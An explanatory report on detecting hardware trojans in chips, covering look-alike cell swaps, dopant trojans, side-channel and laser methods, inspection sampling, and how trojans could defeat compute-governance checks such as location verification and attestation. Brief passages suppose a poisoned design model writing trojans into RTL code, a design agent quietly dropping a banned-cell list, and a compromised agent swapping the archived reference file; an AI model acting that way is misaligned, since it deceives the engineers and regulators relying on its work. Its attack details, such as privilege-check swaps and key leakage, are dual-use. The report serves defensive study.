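Two vias match if they are closer together than half the process's minimum spacing. The similarity of two via patterns is the number of matching vias divided by the total number of distinct vias, so identical patterns score 1. For example, two versions of an OR gate had 16 distinct vias in total, of which 12 matched, so their similarity was 12/16 = 0.75.

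Most pairs were easy to tell apart. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre library. But five pairs of different cells in the 28-nanometre library scored exactly 1. Four consisted of a buffer and an inverter, and the fifth consisted of an XOR gate and an XNOR gate. The 90 and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. The 65-nanometre library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97.

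These pairs are convenient for an attacker because the two cells give opposite outputs. A buffer passes on its input and an inverter reverses it, so swapping one for the other flips every bit on that wire.

A sharper picture of the same layer would not help with an identical pair, because the vias do not differ. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front could distinguish some look-alikes, such as an inverter and a NOR gate in the 40-nanometre library. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts little or no visible difference between the XOR and XNOR gates at 90 nanometres, even in that layer. It also predicts that the problem will be worse in newer processes, because their cells are more regular. That is plausible, but the study used only one library for each process, so some of the jump at 28 nanometres may be peculiar to that library.

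Picture quality was not what hid the three missed cells, because a better program found them in the old images. The 2023 program flagged a cell if it looked too little like its own type. The new one flags a cell only if another type fits clearly better. A false via caused by dust rarely makes a cell resemble some other type, so it seldom raises an alarm. On the original 24 swaps the new program missed none, although its false alarms varied widely:

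| Process | False alarms on swapped cells, Puschner and colleagues | False alarms on swapped cells, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 343 | 91 |

In the 65-nanometre images, the new program misidentified bright blemishes as vias. The older method works better on such images, so the researchers recommend using the two together.

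Finding 24 out of 24 is a good result, but the test was small, so the true miss rate for random swaps could still be as high as 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The test was also no longer blind, because the 2023 paper had printed pictures of altered cells.

In a much harder test, the researchers also took every copy of each look-alike cell and checked whether the program would notice if the layout file listed the other cell of the pair. It usually failed for the five identical pairs at 28 nanometres, but did far better on the next five pairs, which scored 0.99. An inspector can therefore expect this program to find a careless swap but miss one made by an attacker who has studied the library.

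### A privilege check defeated by a few swaps

To show what such an attacker could do, the researchers used Ibex, an open RISC-V processor core with memory protection. They produced complete layouts for the 65- and 28-nanometre processes, then altered the circuit that decides whether the current program has enough privilege for an operation. Three XOR–XNOR swaps at 65 nanometres, or two inverter–buffer swaps at 28, made the circuit always grant permission. Any program could then have read secret keys from protected memory or bypassed the checks on the software that starts the machine.

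The new cells connect to the surrounding wires at the same points as the old ones. The attacker therefore needs no empty sites or free tracks, and defences that fill or remove gaps would have no effect. One person with access to the layout file could make the change without the rest of the foundry knowing.

Nobody manufactured the altered processors, so the researchers inferred how they would look from existing pictures of the same cells. The inference is stronger for the 28-nanometre version, where identical pairs exist. For one of the closest XOR–XNOR pairs at 65 nanometres, the program missed about half the swaps. If an attacker made three such swaps and the misses were independent, all three would go undetected only about one time in eight.

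The trojan also has no trigger, so an engineer can easily catch it by running a user-mode program that tries to read protected memory. Any serious test of a privilege check includes such a program. The researchers acknowledge that a version with a rare trigger would need many more swaps. An attacker would have to find a look-alike for each swap or risk the inspector noticing one.

### Leaving look-alike cells out of the design

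As a simple remedy, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* proposes avoiding both cells of every identical pair. The designer calculates the similarity scores for the library once and gives the synthesis and layout software a list of cells it must not use. At 28 nanometres, the list covers nine types of cell, because one buffer belongs to two pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so the list has 72 entries.

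An attacker can still use the banned cells because they remain in the foundry's library. But no cell in the design looks like them any more, so swapping one in will stand out under the microscope.

On the 28-nanometre Ibex layout, the ban increased area by 0.013 per cent, delay by 0.047 per cent and power by 0.022 per cent. That layout ran at only 50 MHz. The increases would probably be larger on a fast AI chip, which depends more on having the right buffer in the right place. Even if the extra power were a hundred times greater, it would be about 2 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for TroLLoc's locks.

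The list is a setting in the design software, and an agent trying to save area might remove it. Engineers can catch this by searching the final netlist for the 72 names, which takes seconds.

A company that has the detailed geometry of its cell library can calculate the scores without photographing a chip. Otherwise it has to photograph one made with the library. For the 28-nanometre chip, finding the vias took 20 hours on a laptop and building the models of the cells took another two. A person then spent two to four hours checking them. The results apply to every later chip that uses the library. The researchers call on foundries to require a minimum visible difference between any two cells, which could spare customers this work.

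### Trojans that do not change any shapes

Some trojans leave every shape on the chip as the designer drew it. Pure silicon conducts poorly, so factories add traces of other elements, called dopants, in selected places. There are two types of dopant, and a transistor works only if each region has the right one. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed making trojans by changing only the dopants. A transistor with the wrong type can be permanently on or off, which can fix a gate's output at 0 or 1. The vias, trenches and wires don't move, so an ordinary image still matches the layout file.

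Becker and colleagues worked through two cases: a random-number generator, and a component of an encryption circuit designed not to leak secrets through its power consumption. A random-number generator is a tempting target because its output is supposed to look meaningless. If its 128-bit keys depended on only 32 unpredictable bits, they could still look random to a user. But an attacker who knew how the generator had been altered would have only about 4.3 billion keys to try, which would take 43 seconds at 100 million keys a second.

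A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that dopants are visible after all. They used passive voltage contrast, an existing technique for finding faults in chips. The microscope's beam leaves electric charge on the metal contacts. How easily this charge drains depends on the silicon underneath, so contacts above different dopants differ in brightness.

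Sugawara and colleagues showed this on a chip made for the purpose. The chip used the principle behind the 2013 trojans to hide its circuits from people who might copy them, but did not contain the trojans themselves. This is good evidence that an inspector can read the dopants in a small area. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* predicts that uniformly good images of a whole chip's dopants would be expensive and hard to obtain, and leaves them out of its own method. A company could reasonably reserve the technique for small blocks such as the random-number generator. The technique might also distinguish some of the look-alike cells.

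### How long a large chip takes

The 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours to photograph, and the area was less than a square millimetre. At the same rate, one layer of an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would occupy one microscope for

(800 / 0.962) × 36 hours ≈ 29,900 hours,

or about 3.4 years without a break. With a hundred microscopes, it would take around 12 days.

A newer process makes this worse, because finer features need smaller pixels. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels. Suppose the inspector needs pixels one nanometre wide and the beam spends two microseconds on each. The images of one layer then contain 8 × 10^14 pixels and take about 51 years to capture. At one byte per pixel, they fill 800 terabytes.

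These figures also cover only the layer that contains the cells. An attacker who moved a wire in the metal above would leave every cell unchanged, so the inspector would have to photograph the wiring too, removing one layer at a time. The upper layers take less time to photograph because their features are larger.

False alarms also increase with the area. The first program's 360 alarms at 28 nanometres would become about 300,000 on the large chip. If a reviewer needs ten seconds for each, reviewing them all would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. At the newer program's rate for swapped cells, there would be about 90,000 alarms, which would take a little over six weeks to review.

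Photographing only the parts that matter most to security is more realistic. Ten square millimetres around the privilege check and the memory that stores the keys would take about 16 days at the 28-nanometre rate. These are good places to look because a trojan has to connect to something valuable. But a sensitive wire may run well beyond the photographed area, and the attacker could connect to it there.

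Some electron microscopes scan faster by using dozens of beams at once. If a 61-beam instrument worked at the full speed of 61 ordinary ones, it would cut the 3.4 years to about 20 days. Methods that leave the chip intact would be better still, because the buyer could then install the same chip they inspected. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, X-ray methods that show enough detail still need a particle accelerator as their source, and infrared imaging lacks the necessary resolution.

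Companies can already pay for some of this work. Fraunhofer's *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement* (2026) describes a German institute that analyses chip layouts at high resolution, mainly to help smaller companies prove that a competitor has infringed a patent. In *Patentstreit*, von Rekowski (2026) reports that the institute's researchers in Munich expose a chip layer by layer and also look for signs of manipulation. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published imaging times for a complete chip to replace the 2023 figures.

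### How many chips to inspect

An inspection destroys the chip, so the buyer has to judge the remaining chips from a sample. Suppose 1 per cent of a large delivery contains a trojan. The chance that 50 randomly chosen chips include none of the altered ones is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605,

or about 60 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one requires 299 chips. For chips the size of the 28-nanometre one, photographing 50 would take one microscope 75 days, and 299 would take about 15 months. For the large AI chip, even 50 would take some 170 years.

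The easiest way to alter a chip at the foundry is to change the masks or the layout file behind them. The foundry prints every chip from the same set of masks, so the change appears in every chip. Inspecting one chip thoroughly is then enough, if the method can detect that kind of trojan. To alter only 1 per cent of the chips, the attacker would need a second set of masks, which would be expensive and hard to hide from other foundry staff.

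Small chips are an exception, because a mask often holds several copies of a small chip and an attacker could alter just one of them. If one copy in four is altered, a random sample of 11 chips has about a 96 per cent chance of including a chip printed from it. An 800-square-millimetre chip nearly fills the largest area that a standard mask can print, so the mask has room for only one copy.

The buyer should choose the samples at random from the delivered chips, because a supplier who picks them can pick clean ones. Chips from general stock are also of little use if somebody has prepared a special batch for one customer.

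### When a model produced the layout file

Puschner and colleagues assume that the original layout is free of trojans, and so does *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. This is a strong assumption for a chip from a machine-learning design flow, because a poisoned model could write a trojan into the RTL code. The chip would then match the layout file cell for cell, and the inspector would find nothing wrong.

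In the 2023 experiment, the researchers altered the layout files and left the chips alone. Their program still worked because it only detects differences between the chip and the file, and can't determine which one is wrong. So an alarm in a real inspection could mean that the foundry changed the chip or that somebody changed the company's copy of the file.

A layout from a placement model is no harder to inspect than a conventional one, because the program needs the type and position of each cell, whether or not an engineer would have put it there. The extra work comes earlier, in checking the RTL code and proving that the layout matches it.

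The company also has to make sure that the inspector uses the same file that passed those checks. If the same agent exports the layout to the foundry and manages the company's archive, an attacker who compromises it could have it send an altered file and store a copy as the reference. The inspector would then find no difference between the chip and the reference. Before opening the first chip, the inspector should check the archived file against a hash recorded at sign-off and stored where the agent can't access it.

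## Measuring working chips against a reference

Electrical and optical measurements leave a chip usable, so a buyer who has had a few chips photographed under a microscope can test all the rest before deciding whether to install them. A trojan draws current, slows the signals it connects to and alters the chip's electromagnetic emissions, sometimes without changing any output. Engineers call such indirect evidence a side channel. The hard part is finding out what a clean chip's measurements should be.

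### Fingerprints from a destroyed sample

*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) takes its reference from the delivered chips. The tester runs the same inputs through a batch of chips, records their power consumption, then destroys a few, layer by layer, to confirm that they match the masks. If they do, the batch's statistics become the golden reference, or fingerprint, and the tester uses a statistical test to check whether each remaining chip fits it.

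Averaging repeated measurements removes most of the instrument's noise, but chips still differ because no factory can make two with identical transistors. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used signal processing to look for parts of the power signal where clean chips hardly differ and a trojan would stand out. They simulated encryption circuits with manufacturing variations of 2, 5 and 7.5 per cent, and trojans that took up between 0.01 and 10 per cent of the chip, according to UNM's lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017).

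*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) puts the usual limit of side-channel analysis at trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. On a chip with ten billion transistors, one ten-thousandth is a million transistors, while the A2 trojan adds only two cells. An attacker can also make a larger trojan hard to measure. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan built one that used power gating, which cuts off the supply to idle circuitry, and showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting while dormant.

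A newer approach replaces the statistics with a trained model. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) train a network on power measurements from microcontrollers they assume are clean, then flag devices that behave differently. They propose it as a middle step between quick functional tests and laboratory analysis, which can take days or weeks per device. The method still depends on clean chips for its training data, and if those microcontrollers contain a trojan, the network will learn to treat it as normal.

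### How many chips a small difference takes

Suppose a trojan raises a chip's power consumption by δ = 0.1 per cent, and clean chips vary with a standard deviation of σ = 5 per cent. The trojan's effect is then one-fiftieth of the ordinary variation, so nobody could pick out an altered chip by its total power. Averages are steadier. If the tester compares the average of n suspect chips with the average of n clean ones, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). For the trojan's effect to equal three standard errors, the tester needs

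n = 2 × (3σ/δ)² = 2 × (3 × 5 / 0.1)² = 45,000

chips in each group. Even this assumes that all the suspect chips contain the trojan and that nothing else separates the groups. If the suspect chips came from a different production run and used 0.5 per cent more power for that reason alone, the difference would look like a trojan five times larger.

Because n depends on the square of σ/δ, small improvements in the measurement greatly reduce the number of chips needed. If the tester can activate one-tenth of the chip at a time, the trojan adds about 1 per cent to the power of its own region, and n falls to 450. Comparing that region with its neighbour also cancels much of the variation, because manufacturing tends to make both fast or both slow. If the remaining variation is only 0.5 per cent, n is 4.5, so five chips per group are enough.

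Measuring several quantities on each chip also helps. Chips with fast transistors tend to draw more current, so a chip's speed predicts part of its power consumption. If the correlation between the two is ρ, allowing for speed multiplies n by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.99 reduces n from 45,000 to about 900. The gain disappears if the trojan shifts speed and power in the same way as ordinary variation.

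### Comparing regions of one chip

Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, use this cancellation. They choose inputs that keep one region busy and the others quiet, measure the current I₁ or I₂ that each region draws, and calculate

S = (I₁ − I₂) / I₁.

A region's current is roughly the number of gates switching in it, multiplied by a factor that is nearly the same across the chip. This factor cancels in S, so if 1,000 gates switch in one region and 800 in the other, S is 0.2 on both fast and slow chips. Trojan gates that switch in only one of the regions change S, even if the trojan never activates.

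In simulations of an arithmetic unit, with a trojan that took up less than 0.01 per cent of the area, the test caught 94.1 per cent of the altered chips and wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of the clean ones. Du and colleagues then programmed a small processor into ten FPGAs and added a trojan to two of them. The test identified both and located the trojan in the subtractor. This result is weak evidence about false alarms, though, because the clean FPGAs in the test were also used to set the limits.

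The method assumes that manufacturing variation affects neighbouring regions in the same way. It also needs an expected value for S, which Du and colleagues take from clean chips or from simulation, so it reduces the need for a clean chip but doesn't eliminate it.

UNM describes testing a similar idea on 45 real chips from a 65-nanometre process. The researchers measured the steady current through four supply connections and imitated a trojan by switching on a transistor that drew 8 to 62 microamps. On clean chips, the currents at any two connections lay close to a straight line, and a trojan could move a chip's currents away from that line. Correcting for differences in wiring resistance exposed more of the trojans. The clean reference came from the same chips with the imitation trojans switched off, and no buyer could obtain a reference that way.

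Many AI processors contain dozens of copies of the same core, which should make comparisons easier because identical blocks should behave identically. This assumes that the attacker altered some copies but not others. However, a layout file can store a repeated block once and refer to it wherever it occurs, so one change to the stored block could alter every copy.

### Timing signals along their paths

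A trojan that is tiny compared with the whole chip can still slow one path noticeably. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean copies of an encryption circuit and 800 copies with trojans, varying the gates' delays by up to 7.5 per cent. They applied 163 test patterns and timed 64 outputs for each, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced the delays to three numbers and drew the smallest convex shape that contained all the clean chips. They treated a chip as suspect if it fell far outside any one of these shapes.

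In a delay test, how a trojan connects to the circuit can matter more than its size. The test caught every copy of three trojans that each occupied 0.13 per cent of the circuit, but only 36 per cent of the copies of a fourth that occupied 0.76 per cent. The three small trojans put an extra gate in the path of a signal, while the larger one only tapped a wire, which slowed the signal much less.

*Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava, 2022) compares paths within one chip, so it doesn't need clean chips as a reference. The method pairs a path through a rarely switching wire, where an attacker might put a trojan, with another path that has the same number and types of gates. Chip-wide variation changes both delays together, so an extra gate in one path shows up as a difference between them. If no matching path exists,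 the designer adds gates to create one.

In simulations of standard benchmark circuits, this method caught every trojan, with a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent. It assumes that the attacker changed only one path of each pair, and that variation within the chip is too small to be mistaken for the effect of the extra gate. Like Jin and Makris's test, it is poorly suited to detecting a trojan that does not insert a gate into a path.

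### Predicting the reference by simulation

The designer can also calculate what a clean chip should do. UNM describes a 2016 method that needs only one simulation per test input, using a chip with average transistors. Small timing circuits on the real chips measure path delays to within about 25 picoseconds, and the tester averages each path's delay over many chips. Averaging reduces random variation but not the delay caused by a trojan present in every chip.

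Comparing chips against a simulation is useful when the foundry has altered the masks, because every delivered chip would contain the same trojan and comparing them with each other would not reveal it. This assumes that the simulation matches the foundry's process closely enough for a trojan's delay to exceed the simulation's error. The foundry usually supplies the data for that simulation, and it could hide the trojan's delay by reporting its transistors as slower than they are.

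Some chips store a simulated reference for use in a built-in self-test. The test applies a fixed set of patterns, compresses the responses into a signature, often of 32 bits, and compares it with the expected one. Dubrova and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows the patterns can adjust a trojan until the signature matches. They propose making the patterns depend on a key that the user or a trusted company loads after manufacture, which means the buyer must trust whoever holds the key.

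### Comparing a chip with its own past behaviour

A trojan that switches on partway through a test may change the chip's electromagnetic emissions from that moment. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a way to look for this change without a clean chip or design files. A probe held over the chip records its emissions during each operation. Software converts each recording into a map of energy by time and frequency, reduces the map to one number, and checks whether the numbers form one group or two. If there are two, it treats the larger group as normal.

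In one experiment, an encryption circuit ran on an FPGA without a trojan and with each of four trojans. The clean circuit's recordings formed one group. Each trojan produced a second group, containing 21 to 50 per cent of the recordings.

Those high shares are a weakness of the experiment. The method flags a chip only if at least 20 per cent of its recordings look abnormal, although Tahghigh and Salmani expect triggered trojans to appear in just 2 to 5 per cent. One of their trojans was active in about 106 of 1,000 encryptions, yet the software classed 21 per cent of the recordings as abnormal. At least half of those were therefore ordinary encryptions, and without them the method would not have flagged the chip.

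This method doesn't need a clean chip, but it assumes that the trojan fires during only part of the test. An always-on trojan would produce one group, as would a trojan with a 64-bit trigger that never fired. A chip that does two kinds of legitimate work might produce two groups.

Sensors inside a chip allow testing to continue throughout its working life. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes coils in the top metal layers that switches can reshape to focus on one part of the chip. An operator who relies on these sensors assumes that any trojan was inactive when they recorded normal behaviour, and that the foundry built them as designed. Dubrova and colleagues warn that a manufacturer can tamper with detection circuitry too.

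### COVERT and processors without design files

A test that works only when the trojan activates needs programs likely to trigger it. *COVERT* (January 2026) generates such programs for a purchased processor by analyzing a different processor whose design is public. Processors with the same instruction set share many rare events, such as a misaligned memory access, even if their circuits differ.

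The method first runs ordinary benchmark programs on a simulation of the open processor. If a wire is 1 in a share p of the clock cycles, its rarity score is

θ = min(p, 1 − p).

For a group of wires, θ is the share of cycles in which their combined value changes. Signals with θ of 0.05 or less count as rare. Software traces each rare signal back towards the instructions that control it. A language model then describes the rare event and writes a program to cause it. If the program fails to compile, runs too long or doesn't cause the event, the model receives the result and tries again.

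The researchers wrote their programs for one OpenRISC processor and ran them on two others, which they treated as black boxes. On Marocchino, which has the same instruction set, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rare events (83 per cent). On PicoRV32, which has a different instruction set, translated programs caused 86 of 101 (85 per cent). For triggers that need several events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in the decoder and arithmetic unit.

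The events that the programs missed were mostly those an attacker would prefer. Of the 60 events they never caused on Marocchino, 51 were in the rarest group. The researchers also expect lower coverage if the bought processor has features that the open one lacks, such as memory protection, which includes privilege checks. The list of events also might not include an exact 64-bit value in the data.

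These percentages measure events reached, not trojans detected. Both target processors were open designs running in simulation, so the researchers could look inside them to check whether an event had occurred. The buyer of a real chip can observe only its outputs and side channels. *COVERT*'s programs would therefore work best alongside a measurement like Tahghigh and Salmani's, with each program repeated often enough for the trojan's activity to form a visible group.

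### Reading dormant circuits with a laser

Laser logic state imaging does not require the trojan to activate. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser can reach the transistors through the back of the chip. The operator stops the clock and raises and lowers the supply voltage slightly, about 80,000 times a second. These voltage changes alter the charge in each transistor, and therefore how much light it reflects, by an amount that depends on whether the transistor is on or off. A detector tuned to the frequency of the voltage changes turns the scan into an image of the circuit's state.

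In *Trojan Awakener*, Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2021) photographed a clean design on an FPGA, changed the design, photographed it again and subtracted one image from the other. They tried this on three FPGAs, two from 28-nanometre processes and one from a 20-nanometre process. They could see when a single logic element came into use, when a few bits of its configuration changed, and when a wire took a different route. They also added two benchmark trojans, one with six extra gates and the other with a 15-state counter. Both trojans were visible, while two images of the same clean design showed no clear differences.

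This is good evidence that the method can reveal a dormant circuit, but Krachenfels and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They changed only the FPGAs' configurations, not the silicon. They expect the method to reveal an analog trojan such as A2, or altered dopants, but tested neither. On an ordinary chip, an inspector could compare the transistors with the layout file instead of a clean chip, but would have to trust the file and could miss a change confined to the metal wiring.

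The inspection leaves the chip intact but requires changes to its circuit board. Krachenfels and colleagues removed the capacitors that steady the supply voltage, and on two of the boards they also replaced the voltage regulator. They suggest that board designers add switches to disconnect the capacitors during an inspection. The chip's package must also give access to the back of the silicon, as most packages now do. One package had a lid, which they removed with a knife after leaving the package in a household freezer.

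Newer chips are harder to read because the laser spot cannot shrink with the transistors. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) gives the smallest distance a microscope can resolve as

R = 0.61 × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA describes the lens. Krachenfels and colleagues used light of about 1,300 nanometres and a lens with an NA of 0.71, so R was about 1,100 nanometres. A special lens pressed against the silicon, with an NA of about 3, brings R down to around 200. Even then, according to *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security*, a spot on an advanced chip often covers a cluster of gates that is very hard or impossible to interpret.

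Krachenfels and colleagues are more hopeful. The laser moves in steps of a few nanometres, so neighbouring pixels contain different mixtures of the same signals, and Intel has read single inverters on a 14-nanometre test chip. But the trade magazine EDFA (2024) reports that signals from adjacent transistors increasingly mix below 16 nanometres. An inspector may still notice a change where signals mix without being able to identify the gate.

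Some of the newest designs would block the laser by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Researchers at NVIDIA and the X-ray company Sigray, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices*, expect this to "greatly reduce the usefulness" of near-infrared methods and are investigating X-rays instead. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) reports that leading chip companies are preparing to put such designs into production. Advanced AI processors are therefore among the chips least suited to this inspection.

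Scanning is also slow. The fastest scans in *Trojan Awakener* took 2.1 milliseconds per pixel. At that rate, with pixels 250 nanometres wide, scanning an 800-square-millimetre chip would take about ten months, and scanning only the ten square millimetres around the privilege check would take about four days.

### When every chip carries the trojan

If a poisoned model wrote the trojan into the RTL code, the foundry will build it into every chip. A tester who follows Agrawal and colleagues' method will destroy a few chips, find that they match the masks, and declare them clean. The trojan's power consumption then becomes part of the reference fingerprint. Measuring more chips does not help, because there are no clean chips to compare against.

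The other references have similar trouble:

| Reference | Trojan added by the foundry | Trojan already in the layout file |
|---|---|---|
| Chips confirmed by destroying a sample | Detectable if the reference chips lack it and its effect is large enough | Part of the fingerprint |
| Simulation of the layout | Detectable if the simulation is accurate enough | Part of the prediction |
| Matching paths or regions | Detectable if only one of the two changed | Usually part of the expected difference |
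| The same chip at another time | Detectable if it fires during the test | Detectable if it fires during the test |
| Laser image compared with the layout | Detectable if the transistors are readable | Matches the file |

Only the comparison over time works equally well wherever the trojan came from, but it needs the trigger to fire. Having a second, unrelated tool lay out the reviewed RTL code would usually not provide a reference good enough to reveal a small trojan. Even two trojan-free layouts of the same circuit have different wire lengths and gate sizes, and those differences would usually hide the trojan's effect on power or delay.

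A fingerprint is valid for only one version of the layout. If an agent improves a block's timing shortly before manufacture, simulations and measurements of the earlier version no longer apply. The company should therefore freeze the layout before preparing the reference.

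## Deciding whether compute-governance rules can rely on the chip

Compute governance means regulating AI through the computing power it needs, and several proposals would build the checks into the hardware. A trojan in one of these hardware-enabled mechanisms could make a smuggled chip appear to be in the right country, or let an outsider switch off a data centre. A company that tests chips for its own use can decide how much risk to accept, but a government that relies on chips to enforce a rule has a harder problem because the chips are in buildings owned by the people it wants to check.

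### Four functions and the circuits behind them

Location verification is the function closest to everyday use. As ActuIA's *Foster Bill* explains, the chip communicates with a secure server, and the time its reply takes shows which country it is in. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds puts the chip at a distance of at most

d = 300 km × t / 2.

If the server is in Singapore and the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying a reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner.

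The server also needs to know which chip replied. It sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it with a private key that should never leave the chip. Anyone with a copy of that key could answer from a machine next to the server while the chip was in another country.

A trojan can leak the key without touching the circuit that stores it. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the chip computes

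s = (h + r × x) / k (modulo a fixed large number),

where x is the private key, h is a fingerprint of the message, k is a new random number and r depends only on k. The chip sends r and s. Someone who can predict k can rearrange the formula to get

x = (s × k − h) / r,

so a single signature gives away the key. A weakened random-number generator, like the one in Becker and colleagues' work on dopants, would therefore defeat the location check even though every signature was valid. Designers can avoid this by having the chip calculate k from the key and the message. A tester can then load a known key and compare each signature with one from independent software. The chip still needs good random numbers once, to create its real key.

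Other functions would go further. Attestation is a signed report of the software or model that a chip has loaded. Metering measures how much work the chip does, for instance to detect a very large training run. Licence enforcement keeps a chip from working without permission. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a US congressman who designed chips as a physicist, wanted rules to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), in November 2026 he was planning a bill for the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip.

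| Function | Circuits it depends on | How a trojan could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying location | Key storage, random-number generator, signing circuit | Leaking the key, so that another machine can reply |
| Attesting what the chip runs | Key storage, and a small secure processor that starts first and measures the software | Signing a report of approved software while something else runs |
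| Metering use | Counters, their protected memory, the clock | Skipping some operations, or resetting the count |
| Enforcing a licence | Signature check, stored public key, a clock or counter for the expiry date, the signal that enables the chip | Holding the enable signal on |

A few cell swaps were enough to make the Ibex processor's privilege check always grant permission, and licence enforcement is fragile for the same reason. However elaborate the cryptography, its result may end up as one bit on one wire. Designers can make this attack harder by sending the result as a longer code and checking it in several places. A trojan could also disable the chip by holding the enable signal off. A chip with a licence function already contains shutdown circuitry, so the attacker needs to add only a trigger.

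### A trojan that attestation would miss

Another weakness of attestation is that it covers the model that enters the chip, not what the chip does with it. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) put a trojan into a commercial AI accelerator design from Xilinx. The trojan replaces a few of a model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, as they stream into the accelerator.

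An attacker who inserts a trojan usually cannot know which model the chip will run, so Warnecke and colleagues made their trojan programmable. At first it contains only the circuitry to store, find and replace parameters. Once the chip is installed, the attacker extracts the model from the device, calculates which parameters to change, and loads the changes into the trojan. This requires access to both the chip's design and the finished product, which the researchers consider realistic for governments and multinational companies.

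In one test, a hardware trojan in an accelerator changed 30 parameters, or 0.069 per cent of the total, in a model that recognises traffic signs. The model then read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever the image contained a pattern covering 6.25 per cent of it. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24 per cent and did not slow it down.

The model outside the accelerator never changed, so a cryptographic check of it would find nothing wrong, and an attestation would name the approved model while the chip computed with a different one. This is good evidence that a signed report of the software does not prove what a chip computes. The evidence is weaker for large AI systems, because the percentages imply a model of only about 43,000 parameters. The same share of a 100-billion-parameter model would be 69 million parameters, far too many for a small trojan to store. A few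 well-chosen changes might be enough, but this experiment could not show that.

Warnecke and colleagues describe detection as "hardly possible" because the trojan adds so little circuitry and no running time. Its small size alone may not hide it, since the 0.24 per cent it adds is above the usual detection limit for side-channel analysis. The more serious difficulty they raise is that no clean version exists for comparison, because the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan, and the attacker might also be the one running the formal checks. They conclude that the only option left is to reverse engineer the circuit. A regulator could improve on this by requiring access to the RTL code before relying on the chip, so that independent engineers could search the code and run their own proofs.

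### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The United States is close to requiring some form of location check on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally covered almost any kind of safeguard, defining a chip security mechanism as one that relied on software, firmware, hardware or physical security (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

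The act's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China objected in July to adding this and two other export measures. On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed and that congressional leaders would soon release the text. As of 5 December 2026, the act was not law, and its final wording may differ from earlier versions.

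The best guide to the proposed law is the version its sponsor offered for the House defence bill in June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Department of Commerce a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. The department could choose among on-site audits, periodic statements by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks through a server, and any other method it finds convincing.

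The text doesn't require anyone to examine a chip's layout or silicon, and it exempts foundries unless they also design the chips. The closest provision to an inspection requirement is a review, due after two years, of how easily someone could tamper with the mechanisms, what large-scale tampering would cost, and whether the mechanisms might create new vulnerabilities.

Location checks depend on the chip's hardware because the chip must keep its key secret, but audits and company statements do not, so this gap is smaller than it seems. The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware, so at first the checks would have to work with whatever key storage the chips already have.

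*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, supports the bill and claims that it "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The bill's June text is weaker, providing only that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. It also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged, so a foreign buyer could reasonably ask for a plainer ban.

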